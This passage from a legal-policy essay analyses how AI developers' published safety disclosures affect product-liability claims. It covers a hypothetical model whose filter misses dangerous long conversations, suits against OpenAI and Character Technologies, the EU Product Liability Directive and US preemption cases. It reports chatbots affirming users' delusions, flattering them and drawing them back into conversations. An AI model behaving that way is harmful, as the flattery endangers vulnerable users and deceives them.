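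Publishing the card can change this calculation if someone acts on it. Suppose DNA manufacturers read it and start checking suspicious orders more carefully, which cuts the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 per success. The expected loss falls to $1 million, and the better filter would prevent only half of that. Larkfield could then reasonably decide not to pay for the filter, which would break even at a chance of 1 in 2,500.

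The card could also attract attackers. If attempts rose to 12,000, the expected loss would be $6 million, and the case for the better filter would be even stronger.

Real trials rarely have such precise figures. Nobody knows the chance that one dangerous answer leads to an epidemic, and judges ask California juries to decide whether a defendant used reasonable care, not to apply a formula. But developers increasingly include such estimates in their own risk assessments. If Larkfield's managers had seen this table and rejected the improvement, Reyes's lawyers would show the table to the jury.

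### The suits against OpenAI

The injury suits against OpenAI mostly involve people in mental health crises rather than weapons, but they are the best evidence so far of how claimants use a developer's safety disclosures. One example is *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a 2026 complaint from Tech Justice Law. Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, came to believe while using GPT-4o that he was Jesus Christ. According to the complaint, the model repeatedly confirmed this belief and encouraged him before he attempted suicide in March 2025, which he survived. His lawyers bring separate claims over the model's design and its warnings, under both negligence and *strict liability*, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

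They rely heavily on what OpenAI itself has published:

| What OpenAI published | Date | What the complaint takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Using ChatGPT for emotional expression is correlated with loneliness | March 21, 2025 | OpenAI knew about a danger to vulnerable users |
| GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" | April 29, 2025 | The model flattered people to keep them talking |
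| Safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" | August 26, 2025 | OpenAI knew that long conversations were riskier |
| About 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania | October 27, 2025 | OpenAI knew how many people were at risk |
| A model met OpenAI's standards in 27% of challenging mental health conversations | October 27, 2025 | GPT-4o probably failed in about 73% of critical conversations |

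The August statement describes almost the same gap as L-3's. The problem for Lines is that OpenAI published only the first of these items before his suicide attempt, and that was just a week earlier. The others are good evidence that the defects existed, but they don't show what the company knew in March 2025. To prove that, his lawyers will need internal records or earlier warnings from staff, some of which the complaint also describes.

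The complaint sometimes claims too much. It multiplies 0.07% by 800 million weekly users and gets 800,000 people, when the answer is 560,000. The 27% figure is for a later model on deliberately difficult conversations, so it is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary ones. A developer that publishes such figures should expect opponents to exaggerate them, which is a real drawback of disclosure. It can reduce this risk by stating clearly what each figure covers.

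The design claim looks stronger than the warning claim. Lines's lawyers say that adequate warnings would have led him to use ChatGPT less. But by their own account, he told the model that it was manipulating him, and it drew him back in. If he could realize that and still return, an on-screen warning might not have protected him. The same episode supports their alternative design, which is to end such conversations automatically. They point out that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI could answer that cutting off a person in crisis has its own dangers.

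Lines's lawyers also cite an October 2025 exchange in which ChatGPT told him that it couldn't impersonate a divine being. They treat this later improvement as proof that OpenAI could have prevented his delusions all along. In strict liability cases, California's courts don't apply the rule against using later fixes as evidence, so the improvement may count toward the design claim.

In an earlier case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over his suicide. OpenAI published its post about safeguards the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by blaming the boy's misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, according to BAM Law's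 *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*.

That is a reasonable answer to a claim that nobody warned him, but it is less useful against the design claim. His parents could reply that a system that detected the danger 100 times should have done something else by then.

People who never used the product have sued as well. Suzanne Adams, 83, died in August 2025 when her son killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his paranoid delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). Even a perfect warning on his screen would not have reached her, so her case resembles Reyes's more closely than the others do. Survivors and victims' families from the 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued. On November 25, OpenAI was asking a federal court to dismiss those suits, arguing that established law doesn't recognize the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended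 FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

The rulings so far are mostly about procedure. In February 2026, a California Superior Court judge considered a request to coordinate at least nine California cases, including the Raines' (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit by the son's estate in favor of the state case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). Courthouse News reports that the federal judge accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law" on that question. He didn't decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

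In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a family's claims over a teenager's suicide go ahead against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). She was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. The ruling meant only that the family had alleged enough for the case to continue.

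No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI's disclosures protect it from an injury claim or help prove one. Lines's lawyers cite a California statute that bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Developers can still dispute that their product caused the harm.

IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three new suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

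A group of nonprofits has gone furthest by asking a San Francisco court to block the development of models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. According to Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată*, the suit cites executives' own warnings that AI could threaten civilization. The claim is much less conventional than Reyes's because it relies partly on injuries that haven't happened yet.

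### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products. People disputed whether software was a product under the old directive, but the new one expressly includes it.

Suppose Reyes lives in Lyon and L-3 goes on sale in the EU on March 1, 2027. She has to prove that L-3 was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that Larkfield was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

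Warnings count toward that judgment but don't decide it. According to one of the Directive's introductory recitals, a company can't make a defective product safe, or avoid liability, by listing every conceivable side effect.

The Directive's rules on evidence may matter more to Reyes than its definition of a defect. In many European countries, claimants have had few ways to see a company's internal documents. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. Larkfield might have to hand over the logs of its long-conversation test. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also protect trade secrets, but confidentiality isn't a reason to refuse disclosure altogether.

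The court must presume that L-3 was defective in any of these situations:

- Larkfield fails to disclose the evidence.
- L-3 breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm Reyes suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

Reyes might argue that the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks is such a safety requirement. No court has decided yet whether it is. Her argument would be much easier to make if the Commission had fined Larkfield for failing to mitigate the gap.

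The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Reyes shows that what she can't fully prove is at least likely. Larkfield can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Larkfield has a few defenses, and disclosure doesn't strengthen them. It isn't liable if the law forced it to build the product with the defect. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to use a filter that misses 30% of dangerous conversations, so a complete Model Report wouldn't help. Most countries are also likely to allow a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Larkfield could almost certainly not use that defense, because it had discovered this defect and published it.

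The criminal's role doesn't reduce what Larkfield owes Reyes, although Larkfield could seek a contribution from the criminal. The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. If an attacker used L-3 in a cyberattack that shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital couldn't recover its lost income under the Directive.

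### When an agency's approval bars a suit

Larkfield would be best protected in the United States if a regulator had known about the risk and still approved the product. Federal law sometimes overrides state injury claims in that situation, and the U.S. Supreme Court has spent decades working out when it does.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient's artery during surgery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter before it went on sale, and Medtronic couldn't change it without permission. A federal statute barred states from adding safety requirements for medical devices. The Supreme Court held that the patient's claims would add such requirements, so he couldn't bring them.

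The depth of the FDA's review mattered. Twelve years earlier, the Court had let injury claims proceed over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only because it resembled devices already on the market. That kind of review took the agency about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for a full approval.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the closest case to a disclosed AI risk, was decided the other way. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after an anti-nausea drug injected at a clinic entered an artery. The drug's FDA-approved label warned of this danger, but a jury found the warning inadequate and awarded her $7.4 million. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment against the manufacturer, Wyeth, because Congress had not barred injury claims over drugs and FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning without waiting for permission. Wyeth might have won if it had clear evidence that the FDA would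 have rejected a stronger warning.

The Court explained that test in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), a case about patients who broke their thighbones while taking an osteoporosis drug. A drug company has to show that it "fully informed" the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the company it wouldn't approve that warning. The refusal must also have legal force, so an informal remark by an official isn't enough. This is the closest American law comes to rewarding full disclosure with protection from lawsuits. But a company that fully informs its regulator still fails the test if the regulator does nothing.

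If Larkfield had instead hidden the 70% figure from a federal agency, Reyes might not be able to sue over the deception itself. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Court held that injured patients couldn't bring state claims based on a consultant's alleged lies to the FDA, because punishing those lies was the agency's job. The Court also worried that such claims would lead companies to send the FDA large numbers of documents it didn't want. Reyes could still bring her ordinary claims about L-3's design.

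The newest case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), which the Court decided on June 25. John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Court reversed by seven votes to two, and the majority relied on three facts:

- The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.
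- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly considered whether Roundup's main ingredient, glyphosate, causes cancer, and had concluded that this was unlikely.
- Once the EPA approved the label, Monsanto had to use it and couldn't add a cancer warning without the agency's approval.

The majority distinguished *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which claimants challenged a label's statements about how well a pesticide worked. The EPA hadn't reviewed that question when it registered the product, so the claims survived. An agency's approval therefore protects a company only on the points the agency examined.

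Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that Missouri law and the federal statute required the same thing, an adequate warning. In her view, the EPA's approval was only the agency's judgment that the label met this standard, and a court could later find that judgment wrong.

Lawyers differ on how broadly *Durnell* applies. The law firm Dechert expects it to help companies in other industries with similar statutes, such as cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs. In The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), the law professor Michael Herz calls the decision narrow and warns against drawing larger conclusions from it. The two views are mostly compatible, because Congress has also passed preemption clauses for the industries Dechert discusses. Herz adds that *Durnell* doesn't bar claims on theories other than failure to warn. Larkfield might therefore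 still have to answer a design claim even if it had Monsanto's level of federal approval.

### What AI reviews lack

No American review of frontier models comes close to meeting these conditions:

| What has made approval a defense | Frontier AI at present |
|---|---|
| A federal statute displaces state requirements (*Riegel*, *Durnell*) | Congress has not passed one for AI developers |
| An agency decides whether the product can be sold (*Riegel*, *Durnell*) | Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing |
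| The agency has judged the risk at issue in the lawsuit (*Durnell*, *Bates*) | The order's benchmark tests only cyber abilities, so it wouldn't cover L-3's virology risk |
| The company can't change the product's warning without permission (*Riegel*, *Durnell*) | Larkfield can rewrite its card or tighten its filter whenever it likes |
| A fully informed agency has refused the warning, with legal force (*Albrecht*) | No agency has a procedure for refusing a warning about a model |

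The last row shows a separate route to protection, for cases in which Congress hasn't expressly barred state claims. This route is even further from present practice, because officials who review AI models usually want more warnings.

State filings are no better for Larkfield. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave duties under other laws in place, and a state office that receives a document can't create a federal conflict. The history in *Durnell* includes a close parallel. Under the original pesticide statute of 1947, companies had to register their products, but the government couldn't refuse any registration. The Court's reasoning depends on the EPA's present powers, which Congress granted in 1972.

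An order to keep a flaw secret could conflict with a developer's duty to warn. Suppose the government found a way around L-3's filter and lawfully prohibited Larkfield from describing it, because attackers would use the description. Larkfield could argue that it couldn't both obey the order and publish the warning the claimant says it owed. That argument might defeat the warning claim, but it wouldn't explain why Larkfield kept selling L-3 without a better filter.

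Approval that doesn't bar a suit can still be useful as evidence. Under the usual rule in the Restatements, a jury may consider whether a product met government standards but can still find it defective. In rare cases, a judge may treat compliance as conclusive. The 1998 volume suggests this when the standard is recent, addresses the exact issue in the lawsuit, and came from a thorough and expert process. It also advises courts to give compliance little or no weight if the company withheld necessary information from the agency.

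Larkfield's disclosures to the authority could therefore matter a lot at trial. If officials saw the 70% figure, tested L-3 in long conversations of their own, and gave written reasons for allowing its sale, Larkfield would have strong evidence that its decision was reasonable. Reyes could still argue to the jury that the officials were wrong. If Larkfield had shown the officials only the 97% figure, their approval would barely help its defense.
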